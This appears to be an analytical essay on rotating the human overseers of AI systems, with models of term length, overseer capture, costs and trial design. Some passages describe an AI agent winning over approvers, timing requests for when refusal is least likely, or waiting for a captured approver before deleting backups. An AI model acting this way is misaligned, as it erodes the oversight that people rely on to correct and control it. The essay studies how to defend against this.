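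Planted errors are the most practical source of such facts, as long as people create them without help from the system being tested. A system asked to write the errors may leave out the kinds it fails to recognise, and overseers who miss the same kinds would then pass the test easily. Later events provide another check, because the company will eventually learn whether a supplier existed or whether someone had to restore a deleted file. But this evidence arrives slowly and mostly concerns requests that overseers approved, since nobody sees what a refused action would have done.

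An employer could also keep a set of cases decided before it adopted the system, along with the verdicts and reasons, and have each new group of overseers judge the same cases. The original verdicts might be wrong, but neither the system nor the current team could have influenced them. If one group's verdicts differed markedly from the previous group's, the employer would know where to look more closely. The set should stay secret, like the planted errors.

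### When shared change is learning

A change that old and new overseers share may also be an improvement. Suppose approvers once stopped every AI agent that tried to delete a file. Two years later, they all allow agents to delete temporary copies because they have learned that the company can restore them within minutes. The whole team has become more lenient by the old standard, but returning to that standard would waste time without making anyone safer.

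Groups can improve as their members change. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues (2004) in which groups could choose puzzles with small immediate payments or larger delayed ones. As members came and went, the groups gradually settled on the better choice, because existing members steered newcomers towards it. Some of what they told newcomers about the payments was false, so a tradition can lead to good decisions even if the reasons for it are wrong. In another experiment, groups built taller spaghetti towers as their members changed. Mesoudi and Whiten caution that these studies did not test whether one person could have done as well with the same amount of practice.

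People also often ask an AI system for advice because they want to change what they believe or do. Li and colleagues argue that anyone who claims harm has to say which bad outcome they mean and examine whether AI use contributes to it. For an approver, the obvious bad outcome is letting a dangerous action through. Her approval rate alone is not enough to detect this, because it rises both when she learns to recognise harmless requests and when she stops checking them.

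Counting her mistakes in both directions helps to tell these apart. Suppose overseers judge 100 harmless requests and 20 with planted errors.

| Overseers | Harmless requests stopped | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original team | 30 of 100 | 16 of 20 | Starting point |
| Later team A | 10 of 100 | 16 of 20 | Learning, since it stops fewer harmless requests and catches as many errors |
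| Later team B | 10 of 100 | 9 of 20 | Greater leniency, at the cost of missed errors |
| Later team C | 10 of 100 | 14 of 20 | Unclear, since the saving may or may not be worth two more missed errors |

The judgement about team C depends on how much harm the missed errors would do. Missing two more spelling mistakes may be acceptable in return for 20 fewer interruptions, but missing two more payments to false suppliers probably isn't. The employer should decide what it would accept before it sees the results, because managers who have come to trust the system may otherwise find reasons to accept whatever the team has done. The employer also has to update the planted errors when the model changes, or a team could score well by catching faults that the system no longer makes.

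For some judgements, an employer has no known correct answer to test raters against. Raters may come to prefer a chatbot's warm and flattering style, and their replacements may prefer it too because they use similar chatbots at home. People might have discovered that they like encouragement, or they might have learned to expect it from chatbots. The employer can still test some consequences, such as whether people who receive flattering answers make worse decisions. If they do not, whether the new preference counts as drift depends on what the employer thinks a good answer should do for people, which comparing groups of raters cannot settle.

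## How long a term should be

An employer that rotates its overseers has to choose how long each term lasts. With longer terms, less of the work falls to people who are still learning it, but more falls to people whom the AI system has had time to influence. A simple model shows what the best length depends on. Its numbers are invented, so the results illustrate the reasoning and are not recommendations.

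### Influence against inexperience

Suppose an overseer has held her post for *s* months. Out of every 100 flaws in the system's output, she misses

*B*(1 − e^(−*s*/*u*)) + *K*e^(−*s*/*v*)

The part with *B* is influence, which rises from zero towards *B*, reaching 63% of it after *u* months. The part with *K* is inexperience, which causes *K* misses on her first day and falls to 37% of that after *v* months. The model leaves out flaws that any overseer would miss, because they add the same amount however long the term is.

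If a company has several overseers and staggers their terms evenly, a limit of *T* months gives average misses of

*B*[1 − (*u*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*u*))] + *K*(*v*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*v*))

If *B* = *K* = 20, *u* = 24 and *v* = 3, a complete newcomer and a fully influenced veteran do equally badly, but inexperience wears off eight times as fast as influence builds up.

| Term limit | Missed through influence | Missed through inexperience | Total per 100 flaws |
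| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| 12 months | 4.3 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 15 months | 5.1 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 24 months | 7.4 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 60 months | 12.7 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| No rotation, in the long run | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

The total is lowest at about 14 months, but any limit between 10 and 20 months is within 0.4 of it, so an employer with numbers like these would not have to get the limit exactly right. A three-month limit would be about as bad as a five-year one.

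The best time to replace an overseer comes well after she does her best work. In this example, she misses the fewest flaws, about 7 per 100, after seven months, and then slowly gets worse. But a successor would start by missing 20 per 100. Keeping her is therefore better until her miss rate rises back to its average over her whole term, which happens after a little more than 14 months. Hiring and training costs, which are not in the model, would be a reason to keep her even longer.

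### When influence comes faster than skill

If influence builds up with *u* = 1 and everything else stays the same, average misses are 23.2 with a 12-month limit, 20.7 with a 60-month limit and 20 with no rotation. Rotation now increases misses because a new overseer loses her independent view within weeks but takes months to learn the job.

A rough rule covers both cases. Suppose each overseer sees 100 flaws a month and serves for much longer than *u* and *v*. Each replacement then avoids about *B* × *u* misses, because the new overseer starts without the influence, and adds about *K* × *v* misses while she learns. In the original example, a replacement avoids 480 misses and adds 60. With *u* = 1, it avoids 20 and adds 60. If *B* and *K* are equal, rotation helps only when influence builds up more slowly than skill.

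When terms are very short, influence has no time to build up, and average misses approach *K* as *T* approaches zero. Having each overseer serve only once is therefore better than keeping a permanent one if a newcomer misses fewer flaws than a fully influenced veteran. This is most likely for short, self-contained tasks.

Research on habits gives some reason to take the faster case seriously. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits such as flossing, stretching and drinking water. In one of them, people took a median of 66 days to get 95% of the way to the behaviour becoming automatic, with individuals ranging from 18 to 254 days. On the model's influence curve, 66 days corresponds to a *u* of about 22 days. Even the slowest person would have a *u* of about 2.8 months, slightly less than the three months the example allows for learning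 the job.

But a habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them may not form the way a flossing habit does, because the people in these studies wanted to form their habits, while an overseer is supposed to resist hers. Singh and colleagues also rated most of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and in a study of healthy eating only 23% of participants reached the threshold. The figures make *u* = 1 plausible for a habit, but they don't establish that it is right for oversight.

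Changes of AI model can make rotation look better again, because veterans also have to relearn part of the job. In the extreme case, a new model arrives every 12 months and everyone's skill resets to zero, while their trust in the system carries over. With no rotation, average misses rise from 20 to 24.9. If the company replaces its overseers on the day each model arrives, misses are 9.2 with *u* = 24 and 23.2 with *u* = 1. Rotation would then help even in the faster case, *u* = 1, though only slightly. Real overseers keep some of their knowledge, which would reduce or remove this advantage.

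### What successors bring with them

The model has so far assumed that successors arrive with no influence at all. Suppose instead that each one starts with a share *r* of the influence on the person she replaces. After several rotations, the influence on each departing overseer settles at

*B*(1 − e^(−*T*/*u*)) / (1 − *r*e^(−*T*/*u*))

The table uses a 15-month limit and the original values. The last column is the average over the whole term and includes inexperience.

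| Share inherited (*r*) | Missed through influence at the end of a term | Average total misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 17.9 | 21.1 |

With *r* = 0.9, the company would do better not to rotate. The break-even point is about 0.86, so rotation in this example is worthwhile even when overseers inherit a good deal of influence. The first overseer to leave has inherited none, so her misses are the same whatever *r* is, and a pilot scheme that ended with her departure would not show the effect of inherited influence.

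The model also captures the tradeoff in a thorough handover. Suppose that working beside the departing overseer lets a successor learn three times as fast, so that *v* falls from three months to one. With a 15-month limit, this prevents 2.6 misses per 100, but the handover is worthwhile only if the successor inherits less than about 32% of the AI influence her predecessor accumulated.

A term limit can't reduce shared drift. If AI use everywhere makes both overseers and their possible replacements miss an extra 0.5 flaws per 100 each month, they will miss 12 more per 100 after two years, whatever *T* is. A company with a 15-month limit and no inherited influence would go from 9.1 misses to 21.1, even though rotation was working as intended. It would still do better than a company that never rotated, because the drift would affect both.

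### Sudden capture

A single argument or favour might also win an approver over all at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this in each term, and that she then sides with the AI system for as long as she stays in the post.

Over 20 terms, the chance that the system captures someone is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. It makes no difference whether 20 people serve one term each or one person serves throughout. But rotation greatly reduces how long each capture lasts. A permanent overseer captured in the third term stays captured for the next 17, while a rotating one leaves when her term ends. If the chance of capture is constant, the average share of time under a captured overseer is

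1 − (1 − e^(−*cN*)) / (*cN*)

where *c* = −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0202 and *N* is the number of terms each person serves. This gives about 18% for one person serving all 20 terms and 1% for people who serve one term each.

For routine judgements, the damage depends on the share of time an overseer spends captured. Someone who approves purchases makes thousands of small decisions, and each one she makes while captured adds to the damage. Cutting the share from 18% to 1% removes most of the damage.

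A single irreversible approval is different if the AI system can choose when to ask for it. Suppose an agent is seeking permission to delete a company's only backups. It needs just one captured approver at any point in the 20 terms, and the chance of that is 33% either way. Ending that approver's term a few months later does not restore the backups. Rotation does help if someone else sets the date of the decision, because then the agent cannot wait for a captured approver.

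Requiring two approvals would make rotation useful here too. Without rotation, the chance that the system ever has both overseers captured at once during the 20 terms is about 11%. With rotation, it has to capture both in the same term, and the chance falls to 0.8%. These figures assume that both overseers are replaced on the same date and that capturing one doesn't make capturing the other more likely. The second assumption is doubtful for two people with similar training who read the same message.

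### Why hidden capture justifies a schedule

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether to replace a machine part before it fails. In the classical policy described in *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026), they replace a part when it fails or when it reaches age *T*, whichever comes first. If *c*_f is the cost of replacement after a failure, *c*_p the lower cost of planned replacement, and *R*(*t*) the chance that a part is still working at age *t*, the long-run cost per unit of time is

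*C*(*T*) = [*c*_f − (*c*_f − *c*_p)*R*(*T*)] / ∫₀ᵀ *R*(*t*) d*t*

A unique best *T* exists if the failure rate rises with age without limit. If the rate is constant, the formula gives no reason to replace a working part early, since a new one is just as likely to fail the next day. The 2% chance of capture is also constant, so this seems to be an argument against term limits.

The argument fails because the policy assumes that somebody notices a broken part and replaces it at once, but a manager may never notice a captured overseer. If an employer could detect capture within days and the risk of capture were constant, it would have little reason to rotate its other overseers.

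*QFlip* (2019) describes FlipIt, a computer security game introduced by van Dijk and colleagues in which two players compete for a resource, such as a password, and neither learns immediately when the other has taken control of it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a version in which both players move at regular intervals, and calculates the average time the defender holds the resource.

Suppose the defender changes the password every four months and the attacker steals it every month. The attacker steals each new password after half a month on average, so the defender is in control only an eighth of the time. If the intervals are reversed, the defender is in control seven eighths of the time. Similarly, an AI system that could win over any overseer within a month would make a four-month term nearly useless. Rotation works so well in the capture example because a 2% chance of capture per term makes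 the attacker very slow.

Employee fraud offers some evidence about term length. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In organisations with job rotation or mandatory vacations, the median fraud lasted 8 months and the median loss was $65,000, compared with 12 months and $128,000 in organisations without them.

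Every case in the report is a fraud, so these figures cannot show whether rotation prevents fraud. Larger organisations are four times as likely to have the policy, and they more often have other controls that may explain part of the difference. Surprise audits, for example, were associated with an even larger difference in duration (8 months against 16). Because ACFE counts mandatory vacations together with job rotation, some of the benefit may also come from a colleague covering the work for two weeks. An employer could arrange such cover for its AI overseers much more cheaply than a full rotation.

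### If newcomers are easier to capture

Rotation brings in more newcomers, which is a problem if the AI system captures them more easily. The table compares the original assumption with two others, again over 20 terms.

| Chance of capture | Someone captured, no rotation | Someone captured, with rotation | Time under capture, no rotation | Time under capture, with rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
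| 2% in every term | 33% | 33% | 18% | 1% |
| 6% in a person's first term, 1% in each later one | 22% | 71% | 14% | 3% |
| 6% on a person's first day, none afterwards | 6% | 71% | 6% | 6% |

In the middle case, rotation still cuts the time under capture, but it more than triples the chance that the system captures someone. That could be a good trade if the overseer only approves office supplies, but a terrible one if they can authorise an irreversible action. In the last case, rotation gains nothing and gives the system 20 chances to capture an overseer instead of one.

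Radiology studies suggest that inexperienced people are easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

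In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI findings. False findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share among very experienced readers did not change. The gap between experience levels was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where incorrect AI feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6% and radiographers' by 4.3%.

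Experience in these studies means professional training and practice. No participant used an AI tool long enough to show whether experience with the tool itself also protects people. The results are a good reason to choose successors who already know the subject, but much weaker evidence that every newcomer to an oversight post is vulnerable.

### Which quantities researchers have measured

No one has directly measured any of the model's quantities in long-serving AI overseers. Researchers know most about the effect of being new to a job, which they have studied in hospital handovers and auditors' first years with a client. The experiments on AI's influence lasted four weeks at most and did little to test whether people missed flaws.

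An Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, reported by The Decoder, gives a longer view of one habit. New users let the agent act without asking for approval throughout about 20% of their sessions, and this share rose steadily over hundreds of sessions as they gained experience. At three sessions per working day, 750 sessions would take about a year, so a steady rise over that range would fit a *u* of many months better than *u* = 1. But experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, the product improved over the same period, and users who give an agent more freedom don't necessarily miss more of its mistakes.

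Auditing research has estimated how long a firm can audit the same client before quality starts to fall, but the estimates are not very stable. *When Does Audit Quality Start to Decline in Firm Audit Tenure?* (Brooks, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) found that the decline starts after 14 to 16 years in countries with stronger legal liability and after 4 to 10 years in countries with weaker liability. *Estimates of Optimal Audit Firm Tenure Across Different Legal Regimes* (Brooks, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) fitted a quadratic curve to data from 22 countries and put the turning point at 24 years where investor protection was high and 14 years where it was low.

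Even if the turning point were reliable, the best term for an auditor would extend past it, as it does for the overseer who peaks at seven months. If the curve is quadratic and each successor starts at the beginning of the same curve, the best term is one and a half times as long as the time to the turning point. A turning point of 14 years would imply a term of 21 years.

The shape of the curve may also differ between clients. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) summarises a study in which audit quality was lowest in the first year. For private clients, quality soon improved and then declined again in very long engagements, much as in the model. For public clients, it rose slowly throughout, which would leave no reason to rotate.

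Selection bias makes voluntary changes of auditor hard to interpret. According to *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, it also distorts comparisons between long and short engagements. An employer should therefore follow the same overseers over time instead of comparing long-serving overseers with new ones.

An organization deciding how long a term should be should not rely on overseers' own assessments of how well they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success in finding defects varied substantially.

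Planted errors would distinguish the slow and fast cases within about a month. In the model, a new overseer misses 20 flaws per 100 on her first day. After a month she misses about 15 if *u* = 24 and 27 if *u* = 1. Thirty new overseers judging 20 planted errors each would provide 600 results, which should be enough to tell 15% from 27%. Estimating *B* would take far longer, because an overseer with *u* = 24 needs about six years to reach 95% of it.

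The same test is much less precise for one person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, retraining or rotation, which would let an employer rotate only those who drift fast. But an overseer who misses 9% of planted errors on average will usually miss between none and four out of 20, just by chance. An employer would need several months of results before it could fairly treat a rise in misses as drift.

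The chance of sudden capture is the hardest quantity to estimate. If it is 2% per term, a company that watched 100 overseers for one term each would expect two captures and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. It could also miss captures that did happen, because a captured overseer who knows about the planted errors can report them and still approve what the system steers them toward.

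## Rotation in the oversight of AI today

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures for overseeing AI agents. One is to rotate the human overseers, but they do not say how long anyone should serve. AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and they will have to decide how long the same people should stay.

### The proposal and its evidence

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that automation erodes the skills of the people who must step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They use "rotation" to mean moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. An accountant might spend spring checking an agent's invoices and summer processing invoices herself. Unlike a rotating auditor, she would keep working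 on the same subject.

They point out that rotation, like breaks, audits and planted errors, doesn't rely on the overseer's own judgement at the time. That is a good argument for rotating overseers on a schedule, but it isn't evidence that rotation improves their work.

Mitchell and colleagues offer little evidence for rotation itself. They cite a 1996 paper by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on how reallocating tasks between people and automation affects monitoring, and a 2013 paper by Cummings and colleagues on boredom and distraction among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Both concern attention during monitoring, which is more relevant to breaks than to terms of a year or more. Neither is about today's AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues ran no test of their own. They have more support for the claim that long use of automation weakens people's skills. They describe rotation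 in a single sentence and do not mention the drawback of moving someone who has learned how an agent fails.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. If the objection is even partly right, replacing overseers after a short term would waste some of their adaptation.

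Planted errors have a longer history than AI agents. Airport security services use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, to see whether the screener notices. Besides using missed planted errors, which they call "canaries", as a trigger for rotation, Mitchell and colleagues would watch for other signs of declining attention:

- The overseer spends less time on each review but approves as many requests as before.
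- She disagrees with the agent less often over time, or as its work becomes more complex.
- She no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If catching planted errors lets an approver keep a well-paid post, she will look for those errors, which may not resemble the agent's real ones. An approver who wants to leave can deliberately miss a few so that she is moved.

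### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. The passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) sets no limit on how long any evaluator may stay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

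The first team at Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The article mentions no limit on how long an evaluator can stay, though the contract may contain one.

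The arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is less settled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that many details were "still being worked out". The five years are for building capacity and do not indicate how long an individual evaluator will serve. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but this description leaves open whether a company may keep the same auditor indefinitely.

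The EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs and override them. These requirements concern an overseer's abilities, not her time in the role. But an employer whose approvers had stopped reading requests after a year would have trouble showing that they were still alert to automation bias.

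The length of embedded evaluators' tenure matters partly because they can become friends with the staff they work alongside. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators need this openness to do their work, but it also means spending two years, if they stay that long, in friendly contact with people whose decisions they may have to criticise. Those friendships could compromise their independence even if the AI system had not influenced them at all.

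Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that large banks get teams of resident examiners and "rotating staff", and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. The published terms of Anthropic's arrangement do not mention rotating staff.

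Public debate about evaluators' independence has concentrated on money and ownership. The Straits Times reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators at least not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the evaluators' findings. An evaluator who had worked beside the same engineers for six years could still meet all three conditions.

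Gyges raises a problem that rotation within METR might not solve. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. A replacement from METR could have the same friends as her predecessor. Rotating staff within METR resembles changing the audit partner, while bringing in another organisation would be closer to changing the audit firm. Anthropic expects AI developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, so it could replace one organisation while another stayed.

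Moving evaluators between developers would give each company a fresh view from someone who already knows how AI models fail. Accenture plans to work with other developers too. But developers' need for secrecy is an obstacle to rotation. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. If evaluators changed companies every year, developers would have more reason to withhold information from them. A cooling-off period between developers would reduce this concern, but it would also keep scarce experts from doing work they are good at.

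Secrecy also affects the handover, because METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A successor from METR would therefore not have absorbed the team's opinions, which helps if those opinions have drifted. She would also lack the team's confidential knowledge, and unless the agreement let her read the underlying evidence, she would depend on what the team and Anthropic chose to tell her.

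A fixed term could protect evaluators as well as limit them. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If the contract is renewable, Accenture has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. METR is using its own funds, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A two-year term that neither side could shorten or renew would weaken both pressures. The developer would still need a way to remove an evaluator for misconduct, preferably with the agreement of someone outside the company.

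Short stays can also produce results. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, though it is unclear whether they would have found more in three months. Red-teaming suits brief visits because the developer can check each vulnerability after the visitors have left. Brief visits are less suited to checking whether a company keeps its commitments from one training run to the next, because somebody has to remember what it did last time.

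### Choosing a design for each kind of overseer

Raters, approvers, evaluators and board members face different influences, so a single rotation rule would not suit most of them. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each, based on the earlier evidence. No organisation has tested these combinations.

| Choice | Rater | Approver | Embedded evaluator | Board member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
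| What ends the term | A number of answers rated for one model | A number of requests judged, or a final date if that comes first | The end of a fixed contract | A number of years |
| How work is assigned | At random, across several models | At random, within a team that can see earlier refusals | By the evaluator's own organisation | By the board, without management choosing who reviews the system |
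| Cooling-off period | Rating other models, or doing other work | Doing the task without AI | No job or new contract with the developer | No return to the board, or paid work for the company |
| What the handover contains | Scoring rules and examples with known answers | Raw logs first, then open problems, then the predecessor's advice | Evidence and unanswered questions | Past decisions, with the warnings the board rejected |
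| What the AI system remembers about the person | Nothing | Nothing after she leaves | Nothing | Nothing, and the board knows which of its papers AI drafted |

When overseers work different hours, limiting their terms by the number of requests they judge is fairer than setting an end date. A 15-month limit would end two approvers' terms at the same time, even if one had judged 100 requests every working day, or about 31,000 in total, and the other, working two days a week, had judged about 12,500. But in a simple count, a request for a new keyboard counts the same as a request to delete a database. A final date is still useful because the employer can plan ahead and the overseer knows when to expect a successor.

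A test result alone is a poor reason to move an overseer. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of planted errors, and her employer moves anyone who catches ten or fewer out of 20 in a month. She would score that low by chance in about 5% of months, so the employer would wrongly move about 45% of such overseers within a year. The rule would also miss many overseers who had changed, since one whose true rate had dropped to 50% would still pass in 41% of months. Requiring two bad months in a row would cut the wrongful moves to about 2% a year, but it would then take between four and five months on average to find an overseer whose rate had dropped to 50%. The employer would do better to treat one bad month as a reason to re-examine her recent approvals.

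Board members are the furthest from the system. A director who reads four reports a year has little chance to pick up the system's habits, and the managers who write the reports probably influence her more than the system does. She also needs time to learn the business, so her term can run to several years. The system has more influence if it drafts the reports, because the directors then read its account of its own performance. Replacing one director every year would not solve this, since the new director would read the same account. Directors need some information that does not pass through the system, such as the catch rates for planted errors.

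Rotations should be staggered across the whole organisation as well as within each team. If a hospital like the one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* replaced its radiologist, its clinical safety officer and its compliance officer in the same month, it would have newcomers at every level of oversight.

The system's memory is the hardest of these choices to settle, because some memory could help the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could avoid overloading its user by assessing her behaviour and adjusting how it engages with her. It would need information about when she is tired and what she tends to overlook. But the agent could use the same information to time a request for when she is least likely to refuse it. The employer could prevent this by keeping the information in a separate monitoring system that the agent can't read, and by deciding for itself when to slow the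 agent down.

They also propose checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. An employer could similarly compare what the agent writes to new and long-serving overseers. If it explains similar requests at length to a new approver but in one reassuring line to someone with a year in the job, it may have learned what each will accept. But the longer-serving approver may have asked for shorter messages, so somebody would have to read the requests before drawing that conclusion.

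### How many people rotation needs

A cooling-off period increases the number of qualified people an organisation needs. If it has *N* posts, each term lasts *T* months and each person then stays away for *C* months, she fills a post for a fraction *T*/(*T* + *C*) of the time. The organisation therefore needs

*P* = *N*(*T* + *C*) / *T*

people in total. With 40 posts, 15 months on and 30 months off, this is 120 people, of whom 80 are always doing something else.

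| Arrangement for 40 posts | People needed |
| --- | --- |
| No rotation | 40 |
| 15 months on, 15 off | 80 |
| 15 months on, 30 off | 120 |
| 15 months on, 30 off, with one month of overlap at each handover | 129 |
| 5 months on, 30 off | 280 |

Shortening the term requires more people if the time away stays the same. The figures are also based on everyone returning as soon as they are allowed to. With 15-month terms, the organisation has to find and train 32 new people a year if nobody returns, and 16 if half do.

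The other 80 people need useful work. If rotation moves them to unassisted work, they would do by hand the task that the agent does for everyone else. A company that bought the agent to reduce its staff may no longer have 80 such jobs, and keeping those jobs would cancel much of the saving. If every overseer instead worked unaided one day a week, the company would need only 50 people to fill 40 full-time posts, but this would do less to reduce attachment or the wish to hide old mistakes.

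Rotation is harder for small specialist teams. Keeping six evaluators at one AI developer takes 18 people if each works for a year and then takes two years off. Teams of the same size at five developers would take 90 people, all of whom would need to understand advanced models and have no financial ties to the companies. If too few such people exist, shortening the cooling-off period is probably better than lowering the standard for successors. A year off instead of two would reduce the 90 to 60.

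### A trial of rotation

An employer could find out whether rotation helps by randomly assigning approval posts to short or long terms. Suppose half the posts change hands every six months and the other half every 18 months. From month 13 to month 18, the employer plants errors in both groups' queues at a steady rate. Each short-term post would then be on its third holder, who received a handover from someone who had also received one. Counting the errors caught over that holder's whole term, including the first weeks, would capture both the harm from inexperience and the benefit of a fresh view.

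The number of people depends on how small an effect the employer wants to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% of planted errors caught to 60%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If every result were independent, each group would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

planted errors. Results from the same person are not independent, because a careful approver tends to catch most of hers. If each person judges *m* errors and the correlation between her results is *ρ*, the total has to rise by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each group needs about 68 people.

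| Errors per person | Correlation within a person | Fall to be detected | People measured in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 70% to 60% | 68 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 70% to 60% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 70% to 60% | 131 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 70% to 65% | 261 |

Planting four times as many errors reduces the number of people needed by only about a third, and makes overseers more likely to learn to recognise the planted errors. Detecting an effect half as large takes nearly four times as many people. A short pilot could estimate the correlation before the employer commits to the full trial.

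The trial would employ more people than it measured. With 68 posts in each group, it would need 204 people for the short-term posts over 18 months and 68 for the long-term posts, or 272 in total, even if nobody quit. Few companies have 136 similar approval posts, so several would probably have to run the trial together, using the same kinds of planted errors. Some people in the long-term group will leave early. The employer should keep their posts in that group and measure their replacements. Otherwise it would compare short-term overseers only with people who liked the job enough to stay.

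Several precautions would make the result easier to trust:

- The approval software has to block every planted action, so that a missed false payment never reaches a bank.
- People who create the errors should not know which group will receive them.
- Overseers in both groups should meet the errors at similar points in their shifts.
- The employer should also count harmless requests that each group stops, since an approver could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

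Overseers with short and long terms should also work in separate teams where possible. If they share an office, a newcomer may copy a long-serving colleague, or the colleague may become more careful because newcomers keep asking questions. Either would make the two groups more alike than they would be under separate policies. Randomly assigning whole teams to short or long terms would avoid this, but members of a team tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need more people than indicated in the table.

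The employer could use the same trial to test handovers. Half of the short-term successors would get their predecessors' advice on the first day, and the other half would get only the logs for the first month. With just 34 measured people in each half, the trial could detect a large difference but not one of ten points. If the successors who started with the logs caught many more planted errors, the employer would have a reason to delay the advice before paying for shorter terms.
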